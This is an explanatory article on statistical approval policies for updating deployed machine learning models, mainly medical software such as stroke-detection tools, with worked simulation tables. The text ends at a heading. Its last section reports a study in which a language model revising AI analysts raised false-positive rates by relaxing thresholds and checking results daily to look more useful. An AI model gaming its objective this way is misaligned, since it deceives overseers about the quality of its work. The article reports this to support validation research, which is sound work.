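# Approval policies for machine learning updates: approving everything, keeping the first model, or testing against the initial or last approved model

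## What an approval policy for model updates decides

An approval policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides which updated versions of a machine learning model go into use. Developers usually keep changing a model once it is running, by retraining it on newer data, adding inputs or altering its architecture, and each new version may be better or worse than the one it would replace. Much of the thinking about approval policies comes from work on medical software, because switching to a worse version can harm patients and a regulator may have to agree to the rule before the first update exists.

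ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai, is one example. It analyses CT angiograms, which show the brain's blood vessels, for signs of a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a major artery that can cause a disabling stroke. When it finds a suspected blockage, it alerts a specialist, while a radiologist reads the same scan as usual. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, permitted its marketing in February 2018. The agency's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a study of 300 scans, about half of them with a blockage. The software flagged 87.8% of the blockages and sent no alert for 89.6% of the other scans. In the 44 cases where times could be compared, the alert went out after 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes by the usual route.

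Suppose Viz.ai now wants to deploy retrained versions of ContaCT. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) uses ContaCT as one of its examples, giving its accuracy as 87% and 89%, and lists changes its maker might try: training on more images, extracting different image features, or adding clinical details from the patient's records. These retrained versions are hypothetical. In a 2022 filing, also on Innolitics, the product has a new name, Viz LVO, but the same "locked" algorithm, which always returns the same output for the same input and does not change with use.

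By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 machine learning medical devices, and manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for overseeing medical AI once it is on the market. In the European Union, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) reports that the paperwork and expense often lead manufacturers to sell a static model.

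A locked model can still get worse because the world around it changes. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite an algorithm that predicted which emergency patients would need admission to hospital. Its accuracy fell when COVID-19 altered inputs it relied on, such as breathing rate and how the patient arrived. They also warn that an update can degrade performance. A sensible policy therefore has to weigh the risk of refusing updates against the risk of approving bad ones.

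### Why software is harder than drugs

Drug regulators have long dealt with modified products, and Feng, Emerson and Simon borrow much of their statistics from drug trials. But changing a drug or a physical device is often a logistical burden, whereas a software company can replace a model quickly and cheaply. Models can therefore be updated often, and each update is another chance for a worse model to be approved.

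The developer can also design each update using what it learned from earlier ones. Viz.ai, for example, would know which candidates the policy had approved or refused and what the latest data looked like. A company might have an honest reason to accept some loss of accuracy, such as simplifying its model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret. But Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have a financial motive as well as a medical one. Drug companies have changed products to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved version, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products against them. The study therefore allows the developer to propose any change, including harmful ones, and examines how well each policy performs.

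### The update cycle

The cycle repeats at a series of time points, perhaps monthly. First, the developer trains a candidate on data from the deployed product or elsewhere and submits it. The policy then approves or refuses the candidate, in most designs by comparing it with a previously approved version, called the reference model. Hospitals use the most recently approved version, and their work produces monitoring data, which are new cases with an established correct answer. For ContaCT, these would be new scans, each with a neuroradiologist's reading. The developer studies the new data and the approvals so far, then proposes the next candidate.

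A refusal is not always final. In the version of the cycle that Feng and colleagues analyse, the policy can re-evaluate a refused candidate as more data come in, until that candidate's maximum waiting time runs out.

The scheme assumes that the monitoring data represent the patients the product currently serves, and that the model's predictions do not alter the outcome being predicted. ContaCT fits these assumptions well enough, since an alert does not change what the scan shows. A blood test for early cancer, which the study also discusses, fits them badly because the true answer may take up to 30 months to emerge, doctors may define it differently, and the test result is likely to affect what doctors and patients do in the meantime.

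Feng and colleagues allow a policy to evaluate a candidate only on data collected after the developer proposes it. The developer may have trained the candidate on all the earlier data, and a model can score well on its training data without performing well on new patients.

Reusing one held-out test set in every round can lead to approving updates that aren't real improvements. *PACE* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that repeatedly revise their own instructions. The usual rule in that field is to keep any revision that scores higher on a small fixed set of examples, but each score is a noisy estimate of true accuracy. Over many rounds, the agent in effect runs a long series of uncorrected tests against the same noise, so it keeps modifying itself whether or not real improvements are available. An old test set may also lack data that a new model needs. If a new version of ContaCT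 used a clinical measurement that nobody had recorded before, no one could run it on the old cases. Collecting fresh data takes time, since every candidate has to wait for enough new patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity and tests

An endpoint is a performance measure on which a policy judges models. For a program that answers yes or no, the usual endpoints are these two:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
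- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged: true negatives divided by true negatives plus false positives.

A single figure would not be enough, because a program that flagged every scan would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues measured both sensitivity and specificity for the stroke software in a network of hospitals during 2021 (*Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, 2022). Among 3,851 patients, 220 had a blockage of the relevant kind. The software caught 172 and missed 48, a sensitivity of 78.2%. It raised a false alarm for 109 of the 3,631 patients without one, a specificity of 97%.

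The study's monthly figures show roughly what monitoring data would look like in practice. The software caught 13 of 22 blockages (59%) in February, 15 of 19 (79%) in March, and all 12 in June, yet the study found no significant trend in sensitivity over the year. If Viz.ai had installed a new version on the first of March, the rise from 59% to 79% could easily have looked like an improvement. With about 18 blockages a month and a true sensitivity near 78%, the standard error of a monthly figure (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly ten percentage points, compared with about three for the whole year. Running the old and new models on the same scans means both are tested on the same easy and difficult patients, which removes some of this noise but not all of it.

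A hypothesis test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data provide strong evidence against it. For model updates, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is not an acceptable replacement for the reference model, so approval requires evidence that it is. If the data would be sufficiently unlikely under the null hypothesis, the test rejects it and the candidate passes.

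An approval policy can make two kinds of mistake: approving a candidate that is not acceptable, called a false approval, and rejecting one that is. The test level, α, is the highest probability of a false approval that the designer will tolerate in a single test. Feng and colleagues set it at 0.05 for the simple testing policies in their simulations. The test's power is the probability of approving a candidate that is acceptable. Power grows with the number of cases and the size of the improvement, so a policy that has only a month of stroke data will reject many modest improvements.

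A level of 0.05 is fairly strict for one test. But if a developer submits twelve candidates in a year, each just short of acceptable and each tested separately on its own data, the probability that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

A superiority test requires evidence that the candidate is better than the reference, while a non-inferiority test requires only evidence that it is not worse by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin (ε). If the reference model has a sensitivity of 87% and the margin is five percentage points, the data must rule out a sensitivity below 82%. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 84% is therefore acceptable, although it is worse than the reference. A designer may allow this to trade a small loss on one endpoint for a gain on another, or because an endpoint is already close to perfect and they don't want to require further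 improvement.

A recent update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, illustrates the difference between the two tests. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared version 2 with version 1 using a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Even the low end of the interval is a loss of less than ten points, so version 2 is non-inferior. But the interval includes zero, so the comparison does not establish that version 2 is more sensitive.

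Feng and colleagues count an update as acceptable if it is no more than ε worse than the reference on every endpoint and better on at least one.

### Where the question came from

The immediate reason for studying these policies was the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the agency had typically authorised only locked algorithms, and a significant change could require another review. The paper suggested letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the original product. The plan's pre-specifications would state what the manufacturer intended to change, and its algorithm change protocol would state how the manufacturer would make the changes and control the risks. The manufacturer could then release changes within the agreed bounds without further review.

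On the contents of such a protocol the FDA was fairly detailed in some respects. Its list includes rules for collecting data, independence of the test set, performance targets, a plan for the statistical analysis and safeguards against information leaking from test cases that a developer uses more than once. But it did not specify a statistical test, a level or a general rule for choosing the reference model, and it asked readers what further detail they would add. It was seeking early comments and had not yet drafted guidance. (The idea has since become the agency's "predetermined change control plan", on which it issued guidance in August 2025.)

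Feng and colleagues took up the missing piece. They treated the protocol as an automatic rule, which this account calls an approval policy, and compared several candidate designs in simulations. Four of them are simple enough to state in a sentence each:

- Blind approval ("Blind" in the study) deploys every update without a test.
- Fixed approval ("Fixed") keeps the first approved model for good.
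- Initial-model testing ("Baseline") deploys an update if it passes a test against the first approved model.
- Last-approved testing ("Reset") deploys an update if it passes a test against the model now in use.

The study set these beside two more elaborate policies that test each candidate against every model approved before it.

None of the policies is best for every developer, and much depends on the quality of the models the developer proposes. In some of the simulations, the candidates get slightly worse each time. In others, they improve for a while and then alternate between decline and recovery, improve slowly as training data accumulate, or gain four percentage points on both endpoints at every step. The stability of the population also varies. Patients, equipment and medical practice may stay much the same for years, or they may shift. A shift that changes every model's accuracy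 but leaves the better model ahead does less damage to the comparison than one that changes which model is better. The second kind is the hardest case for a policy, because a candidate that beats the reference on January's patients may then lose to it on June's.

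## When one model may replace another, and how a policy is scored

Feng and colleagues state their standard for an acceptable update formally, as a relation between two models, a reference f and a candidate f′. Write mₖ(f) for the performance of f on endpoint k, where larger values are better, and εₖ for the non-inferiority margin on that endpoint. The candidate is an acceptable update if both of these hold:

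- mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every endpoint k
- mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one endpoint k

The values of mₖ are true performance in the patient population. The designer can average them over several time points to smooth out short-term swings. Nobody observes these values directly, so a policy also needs a test.

Neither condition would work alone. Under non-inferiority alone, a developer could replace a model with one that was worse on every endpoint, as long as each loss was small. Requiring superiority on every endpoint would be too strict, both because an endpoint may already be close to perfect and because improving sensitivity can reduce specificity. A yes-or-no program typically computes a score for each patient and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC)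 curve plots the sensitivity and specificity of a model at every threshold, and a better model has a higher curve. Its developer may still pick a threshold that gives up a little specificity for a large gain in sensitivity. The combined rule allows that trade, but a model with a higher curve is still unacceptable if any endpoint falls by more than the margin.

The rule comes from clinical trials with several endpoints. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority*, trace it through earlier work, including a 2001 paper by Bloch and colleagues. A new treatment succeeds if it beats the old one on at least one endpoint and is non-inferior on the rest. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) likewise says that a modest loss of efficacy may be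 acceptable if the product has a clinically meaningful advantage elsewhere, such as better safety or convenience. But sponsors have to fix the non-inferiority margin in advance and, when they compare a drug's efficacy with a rival's, justify it by what the loss would mean clinically. They can't widen it because of an advantage they expect to find.

The harm from a drop in performance can differ a lot between endpoints. In the stroke software's hospital network, which had 220 patients with a blockage and 3,631 without one, losing five points of sensitivity would mean 11 more missed blockages, while losing five points of specificity would mean about 180 more false alarms. The definition therefore allows a separate margin for each endpoint, but it sets no minimum gain. Giving up five points of sensitivity for a tenth of a point of specificity counts as acceptable, although in that network it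 would mean 11 more missed blockages and only about four fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues include a second margin, for superiority, which would let a designer require a gain large enough to matter.

### Why acceptability does not carry along a chain

Suppose the margin is 0.05 on both endpoints, and write each model as (sensitivity, specificity). A developer makes two replacements:

(0.80, 0.80) → (0.775, 0.8125) → (0.7875, 0.7875)

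The first replacement loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity. The second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each is an acceptable update to the model it replaces, but the final model is 1.25 points worse than the original on both endpoints, so it is not an acceptable update to the original.

If the developer keeps going, each further pair of replacements lowers both endpoints by another 1.25 points. After 20 replacements the model is at (0.675, 0.675), although each version was an acceptable update to the one before. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. The step sizes, a loss of ε/2 on one endpoint and a gain of ε/4 on the other, come from Feng and colleagues' simulation of gradual deterioration.

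Requiring a gain makes the decline easier to catch if someone compares each version with the original. Under non-inferiority alone, that comparison would first fail at the seventh replacement, when sensitivity reaches 0.7375, but if a gain is also required, it would fail at the second.

If the margin ε is zero, an acceptable update loses nothing on any endpoint and gains on at least one, so each update in a chain improves the model. With a positive margin, two models can be acceptable updates to each other, as (0.80, 0.80) and (0.775, 0.8125) are, and a developer could switch between them forever.

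### What it means to pass

A policy works from estimates, which it can compare with a margin in more than one way. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) separates three release rules that are easy to confuse. Let D̂ be the estimated change in performance and σ its standard error. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the multiplier z is about 1.645. In the paper's example, the candidate's true change is −0.20, a loss four times the permitted 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10.

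| Rule | Release the candidate if | Probability of releasing the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | 0.067 |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | 0.558 |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | 0.00083 |

Zhang and colleagues give the probabilities for no detected harm and non-inferiority, and the probability for the point estimate follows from the same normal distribution. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only if its estimate plus 0.1645 is below −0.05, which means an estimate below −0.2145. Since the estimates centre on −0.20, more than half are above that cut-off. The non-inferiority rule requires an estimate of at least +0.1145, more than three standard errors above the true value.

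Under the no-detected-harm rule, a model passes unless the test detects harm, so less precise data make it easier to pass. If the developer collected only a quarter as many cases, the standard error would double and the probability of releasing this bad model would rise to about 0.81. With four times as many cases, it would drop to about 0.09. Under the non-inferiority rule, the probability stays below 0.05 at any sample size because the true loss exceeds the margin, and a developer with too little data keeps the old model.

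Feng and colleagues use non-inferiority tests. For such tests, the European Medicines Agency asks for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the margin, which leaves a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding non-inferiority when the true loss equals the margin. The agency also warns that flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which helps an inferior treatment pass. Careless labelling creates a similar risk for diagnostic software, because random errors in the "correct" answers shrink the measured gap between a good model and a bad one.

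With one endpoint, a single confidence interval is enough to test for both non-inferiority and the required gain, as in the Fibresolve comparison. *Through the looking glass* explains that testing for non-inferiority first and superiority second requires no adjustment for multiple testing. Having more than one endpoint raises the risk of a false success. With two, a candidate that is no better than the reference on either has two chances to look better by luck, so testing each for superiority at level α could produce a false success with probability up to 2α. Non-inferiority tests don't have this problem, because the candidate must pass on every endpoint.

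According to Chen and colleagues, earlier methods test superiority and non-inferiority separately, each at level α, and are unnecessarily conservative. Their method applies one adjusted level to all the tests. With two endpoints and α = 0.05, this level lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and in their simulations the method had higher power than the earlier ones. But the adjusted level depends partly on the non-inferiority margin, and Röhmel and colleagues had argued in 2006 that the choice of margin should not affect the conclusion about superiority. The objection seems reasonable to the extent that a margin expresses how much loss is tolerable, since that does not affect whether a gain is real.

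### Subgroups

An update can improve average performance and still harm one group of patients or users. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the cases into predefined subgroups, called slices, and release a candidate only if it shows non-inferiority on every slice. They test each slice at the full level α, however many slices there are. A harmful candidate is worse by more than the allowed margin on at least one slice. It must pass that slice's test to be released, and the probability of that is at most α.

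Simulations tested this with 20,000 trials per setting and 512 examples per slice. The non-inferiority margin was 0.02, and the harmful candidate lost 0.022 on one slice while improving on any others. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32. The rate rose because the rule divided its significance level among the slices, so detecting harm on any one slice required stronger evidence. The non-inferiority rule released the harmful candidate in 2.9% of trials with one slice and 2.6% with 32.

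This protection also blocks some good candidates. One that was truly better by 0.01 on every slice passed in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. It passed every time with 2,048 examples per slice, so more data helps, but the amount needed can be large. The same team tried the procedure on small neural networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit and a margin of three percentage points. All ten candidates failed. With the general-purpose statistical bound they used, even a candidate that scored the same as the old model would need about 6,658 examples per digit to pass. More specialised tests may need fewer, according to the paper. But the stroke software's hospital network saw only 220 blockages in a year, across all ages and types of scanner.

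Feng and colleagues would also let a designer treat performance in each subgroup as a separate endpoint. Their standard would then require improvement on at least one endpoint, whereas a candidate that Zhang and colleagues certify may be slightly worse overall. The certificate covers only one release, and Zhang and colleagues point out that tolerated losses can add up over repeated releases until the model performs far worse than the original.

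### Counting bad approvals

Feng and colleagues judge a policy by the number of bad approvals it makes over many releases. An approval is bad if the new model is an unacceptable update to any previously approved model. In the chain above, approving the model at (0.7875, 0.7875) is bad, even though that model is an acceptable update to the one it replaces.

Their score is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window. Let aₜ be the model in use at time t, and let W be the width of the window. The expected bad approval count at time T is

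BAC(T) = E[ Σ 1{aₜ is not an acceptable update to aₛ for some s < t} ]

where the sum runs over the times t from T − W to T. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average over the randomness in the data.

The count includes both gradual decline and the false approvals that accumulate over many uncorrected tests. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such tests on 100 candidates, each just beyond the permitted loss, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. The probability of making any bad approval in the window is no higher than the expected count, so a policy that keeps the expected count below 0.2 has at most a 20% chance of making one.

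The designer has to choose the window's width in advance. An infinite window would limit the total number of bad approvals over the product's life, which Feng and colleagues consider too strict in most cases. With a width of one, a policy could keep making occasional bad approvals indefinitely.

The formula should be corrected to sum only over the times at which the model in use changes. As printed in both the preprint and the journal article, it also counts periods in which the policy approves nothing. If the same model stays in use from January to February, the formula compares that model with itself, and since no model is better than itself on any endpoint, the comparison adds one to the count. Fixed approval, which never changes the model, would then get the worst possible score. The formula is clearly meant to count only approvals, because the tables give fixed approval a score of zero,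 and the proof bounds the count by the number of null hypotheses that the policy wrongly rejects, which cannot grow while no candidate passes a test.

### Cumulative utility

Counting bad approvals is not enough to judge a policy, because fixed approval scores zero by refusing every update. The count also doesn't reflect the size of a mistake. Approving a worse model adds one whether the model is a tenth of a point or 20 points worse on both endpoints.

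The other score, cumulative utility, is the average performance of the deployed model over time:

E[ (1/T) Σ m(aₜ, Pₜ) ]

Here Pₜ is the patient population at time t, the sum runs from 1 to T, and each endpoint has its own score. Suppose the first model has a sensitivity of 0.80, and a version with a sensitivity of 0.90 becomes available early in the year. A policy that uses the better version for the last ten months of the year has a cumulative utility of 0.883. A policy that uses it for only the last three months scores 0.825. Both end the year with the same model, but the second scores lower because it keeps patients on the weaker model for seven more months.

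Utility can hide a serious lapse, however. A policy that ran a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 for eleven months and one with 0.60 for the other month would score 0.875, comfortably ahead of the slow policy. The bad approval count would register that month if the poor model replaced the good one. Feng and colleagues therefore report both scores. (They also define a more lenient measure, which sets bad approvals against proven improvements.)

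No policy achieves the highest utility with every developer, so Feng and colleagues suggest simulating the rates of improvement that seem likely for a given product before choosing the window, the margin and the amount of monitoring data to collect in each period.

### Settings shared by the simulations

The paper's simulations all concern a program that answers yes or no and is judged on sensitivity and specificity. They all use a test level of 0.05 for the simple testing policies, a margin of 0.05 on each endpoint, and an error window of 15 time points. The scenarios last between 20 and 200 time points.

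A candidate can wait for at most three to ten time points, depending on the scenario, and the policy tests it again at each one. If every test used the full 0.05 level, an unacceptable candidate would get several chances to pass by luck. To avoid this, the simulations use Pocock's method from drug trials, which spreads the 0.05 across all the tests and makes each one about equally strict.

Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times and averaged the number of bad approvals across runs at each point in time. Their tables report the highest of these averages. Fifty runs are enough to show large differences between policies but not to measure rare errors. A count of 0.02 means one bad approval across all 50 runs. Even if no run contains a bad approval, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as about 6%.

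## Policies that run no test: approving every update and keeping the first model

Blind approval makes sense if the developer's new versions are reliably better than the old ones, and fixed approval makes sense if they are likely to be worse. Neither policy uses the monitoring data, so neither can be adjusted if its assumption is wrong.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, treats trust in the developer as an adjustable setting called optimism. Low optimism means assuming that updates rarely help and evaluating each one thoroughly, while high optimism means assuming that most help and approving them readily. Since a good setting is hard to choose in advance, Feng's procedure adjusts it as monitoring data come in. Blind and fixed approval are like the high and low ends of this scale, respectively, without the later adjustment.

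Blind approval always runs the newest version, so its cumulative utility is the average performance of all the versions the developer proposes. The cumulative utility of fixed approval is the average performance of the first model. Blind approval therefore scores higher whenever the average proposal is better than the first model, even if many proposals are bad. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improve for 15 steps and then alternate between decline and recovery. Blind approval made 15 bad approvals in its worst window, nearly every update in that window, but it still averaged 0.762 on both endpoints, compared with 0.697 for fixed approval.

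### The case for and against blind approval

Under blind approval, the developer submits a version and hospitals start using it. Nobody has to label cases to evaluate it, choose a reference model or wait for a result. The best argument for the policy is that testing delays even good updates. In the stroke software's hospital network, for example, a month of data would be too little to confirm a modest gain in sensitivity. If every new version is better, each month of testing keeps patients on a worse model without preventing any bad approvals.

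The drawback is that the deployed model is only as good as the latest proposal. In the earlier chain of updates, each update loses a little on one endpoint and gains less on the other. A model that starts at 80% on both would fall to 50% after 48 updates, no better than tossing a coin. Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern for 200 time points and left blind approval out of the results because it always ended with a completely uninformative model.

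A developer can cause such a decline unintentionally. Repeated overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data, can produce worse versions that look better during development. Training data can also be unrepresentative of future patients, for example if a biomarker stops predicting the disease.

### The case for and against fixed approval

Fixed approval makes no bad approvals because it never replaces the first model. The original evaluation also continues to apply to the product that hospitals use. If ContaCT were updated a dozen times, for example, hospitals would no longer be running the model tested in the 300-scan study that supported its authorisation. Under fixed approval, manufacturers also cannot make changes for purely commercial reasons, and if every proposal is slightly worse than the last, no other policy does better.

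But the bad approval count doesn't reflect faults in the first model. In one of the simulations described below, fixed approval has a count of zero even though it keeps a model that misses 43% of true cases.

Fixed approval does worst when the developer has a lot left to learn. Feng and colleagues point out that a company may be able to collect a representative sample of patients only after deployment. Its first model is then trained on a more limited dataset, and fixed approval prevents the company from using the better data to improve the product. An unchanged model can also lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change, although the two simulations that follow keep the population constant.

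### Retraining on accumulating data

In the first simulation, a developer keeps the same type of model and retrains it as data come in. Each patient has 30 measurements, and the outcome follows a logistic model, in which a weighted sum of the measurements determines the probability of a positive case. The developer fits a model of the same form with a lasso penalty, which sets the weights of less useful measurements to zero. The number of training cases at each time point starts at 20 and grows by five. The simulation lasts 40 time points, and a candidate model can wait up to ten time points for approval.

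Feng and colleagues report these averages, with specificity before sensitivity:

| Policy | Models approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind approval | 39.0 | 3.84 | 0.928 / 0.922 | 0.958 / 0.958 |
| Initial-model testing | 22.1 | 0.10 | 0.884 / 0.845 | 0.958 / 0.958 |
| Last-approved testing | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.879 / 0.840 | 0.956 / 0.956 |
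| Fixed approval | 1.0 | 0 | 0.688 / 0.574 | 0.688 / 0.574 |

Blind approval has the highest utility, and fixed approval trails it by 24 points in specificity and 35 points in sensitivity. The two testing policies are much closer to blind approval. Last-approved testing, for example, achieves about 80% of blind approval's gain in specificity over the first model and 76% of its gain in sensitivity. A hospital would fall short of blind approval by about the same amount if it kept the first model for eight or nine extra time points and then got blind approval's average performance.

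The testing policies end up performing nearly as well as blind approval because a later update can still deliver an improvement they refused. Suppose the model in use has a sensitivity of 0.60 and the policy refuses a candidate with 0.62 because the sample is too small to distinguish the two. The developer keeps retraining and later proposes a candidate with 0.75. The policy compares it with the same old model, and the 15-point difference is easy to detect. Last-approved testing made only three or four replacements, on average, to reach nearly the same final performance as blind approval, which made 38.

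The slower policies also catch up more easily because each new batch of data adds less new information, so the model's performance levels off. This gives them time to approve a version close to the best one. If performance had kept rising at its early rate, they would have stayed behind.

Blind approval makes 3.84 bad approvals in a 15-step window, or about one for every four updates, even though the developer is honest and the training data keep growing. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) explains that more data may improve a model on average, but chance variation in the sample can still make a new version worse than the one in use.

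Most of these bad approvals probably happened early. Initial-model testing approved about 21 updates, presumably mostly late in the simulation, and almost none of them were bad. Blind approval deployed those later candidates too, so they are unlikely to explain its much higher number of bad approvals. The earliest models had very few training cases for 30 measurements, so an unlucky sample could easily lower a model's score on an endpoint by more than five points. Here the damage was temporary because better versions soon followed.

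### Large improvements at every step

In the second simulation, the developer's updates bring much bigger improvements, such as might come from adding a highly informative biomarker or replacing a simple linear model with a more complex one. Each candidate is four percentage points better on both endpoints than the model in use. The simulation lasts 20 time points, with 650 new cases at each, and a candidate can wait for at most three time points.

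Feng and colleagues designed this simulation so that a slow policy couldn't catch up by waiting. Each new candidate builds on the approved model, so after a refusal the developer offers another four-point improvement on the same old version, not an eight-point one. In the retraining simulation, the developer's models improve whether or not the policy approves them.

| Policy | Models approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
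|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind approval | 19.0 | 0 | 0.790 / 0.790 | 0.803 / 0.803 |
| Initial-model testing | 17.2 | 0 | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.803 / 0.803 |
| Last-approved testing | 4.4 | 0 | 0.770 / 0.771 | 0.802 / 0.802 |
| Fixed approval | 1.0 | 0 | 0.682 / 0.682 | 0.681 / 0.682 |

Blind approval is again the best policy, and this time it makes no bad approvals. Compared with blind approval, testing lowers average performance by between one and two points without preventing any bad approvals, and refusing every update lowers it by almost 11 points.

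The table suggests that the large improvements stopped early. Blind approval made 18 updates, and if each had gained four points, both endpoints would be far above 100%. Three such gains would raise performance from 0.682 to 0.802, almost exactly where the three updating policies end. A policy that deployed those three improvements one after another and then stopped would average 0.790 over the 20 time points, the same as blind approval. So the slower policies did catch up, because the developer ran out of large improvements.

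The simulation may therefore understate how much improvement is lost by testing a developer who keeps making progress. Last-approved testing averaged 0.770, which is what a policy would score if it spent about 2.7 time points on each of the three improvements, while blind approval spends one. At those rates, ten time points of uninterrupted progress would give blind approval 40 points of improvement and last-approved testing about 15.

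### Updating on a schedule without a test

A designer who expects updates to help on average, but not every time, can deploy them less often. Zhou and colleagues study schedules that set the deployment dates before anyone has trained the future models. Between those dates, the developer continues retraining the model, but hospitals keep using the version they have. On each date, the developer deploys the newest model without testing it.

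Waiting reduces the risk because the average improvement accumulates faster than the noise does. Let μ be the average improvement per period and σ the size of the random variation. In the mathematical model that Zhou and colleagues use, the probability that an update after h periods is worse than the model it replaces is

Φ(−μ√h / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose μ is half of σ and the product is in use for 48 periods:

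| Periods between updates | Number of updates | Probability that each is worse | Expected number of worse updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 31% | 14.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3 | 2.3% | 0.07 |

Updating less often reduces the expected number of mistakes because there are fewer chances to make one and each update is more likely to be a real improvement, but patients wait longer for good versions. Zhou and colleagues let the designer limit the expected number of worse updates, then search for the schedule with the highest average performance within that limit. To estimate the risks, they repeat the training process on past data and count how often a later model is worse than an earlier one.

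Their analysis also finds that, over a long period, extra safety requires relatively little additional waiting. Dividing the permitted risk by ten adds a roughly fixed amount to the waiting time instead of multiplying it by ten. In experiments on synthetic data and on records from the International Stroke Trial, their schedules outperformed regular updates under the same estimated risk limit. The advantage was largest when the speed and reliability of improvement changed over time.

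The schedule works only if updates improve the model on average, as assumed. If a developer starts submitting worse models in the second year, those models still go live on the planned dates. The risk limit also compares each version only with the one it replaces, so it does not measure gradual decline the way the bad approval count does.

### Blind approval of a self-revising AI agent

AI agents can now propose changes to their own software, so new versions are frequent and take little effort to produce. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested what happens when such changes go live unchecked. They studied two AI analysts, agents that analyse data and use a statistical test to make a yes-or-no decision. One decides whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active substance to the body as the original. The other uses an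 experiment with an online shop's users to decide whether the shop should launch a new feature.

In both cases the serious mistake is a false positive, which means declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not, or launching a feature that does not increase purchases. The researchers wanted a false-positive rate of at most 0.05. Each analyst started with a conservative test, and the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 then proposed ten successive updates. It was instructed to make the analyst more useful, for example by detecting more true effects or referring fewer studies to a human.

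Sun and colleagues compared five ways of deciding which updates to deploy, with 20 runs for each:

- No validation deploys every working update, which is blind approval.
- The improvement test deploys an update if it has higher power than the current version, meaning that it detects more true effects. It does not check false positives.
- The static benchmark checks false positives on one stored set of simulated studies and reuses that set for every update.
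- Learn then Test checks a fixed menu of settings once, before the first update, and allows only the settings that pass.
- Continual validation, the researchers' own method, checks false positives on newly simulated data for every update.

The table gives the highest false-positive rate of any deployed version, the number of runs that deployed a version with a rate above 0.05, and the average power after ten rounds.

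| Method | Drug analyst: highest rate | Runs above 0.05 | Power | Product analyst: highest rate | Runs above 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 0.098 | 20 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.183 | 12 of 20 | 0.22 |
| Improvement test | 0.098 | 20 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.817 | 19 of 20 | 0.53 |
| Static benchmark | 0.060 | 4 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Learn then Test | 0.045 | 0 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0 of 20 | 0.17 |
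| Continual validation | 0.045 | 0 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0 of 20 | 0.20 |

The paper's summary compares rates of 0.098 and 0.183 "without continual validation" to rates of at most 0.045 and 0.044 with it. The two higher rates come from blind approval. The product analyst reached a worse rate, 0.817, under the improvement test.

Blind approval failed because the easiest way to detect more true effects is to say yes more often, which also produces more false positives. In most runs with the drug analyst, the false positive rate passed 0.05 within the first two rounds. The language model often relaxed the test's threshold or switched to a European rule that allows wider limits for drugs whose effects vary a lot. A drug near that rule's cut-off can look more variable than it is by chance, and the analyst then judges it by limits that are too wide. The product analyst's false positives often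 came from checking the results every day and launching the feature on the first day they looked good.

The improvement test shares this weakness and may make it worse. An update that adds a safeguard usually lowers power, so the improvement test rejects it, while approving every update lets it through. Testing the wrong endpoint can therefore do more harm than not testing at all. The version with a rate of 0.817 checked results daily against a loose threshold and launched the feature if any of several measures or user groups showed a gain.

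### How continual validation works

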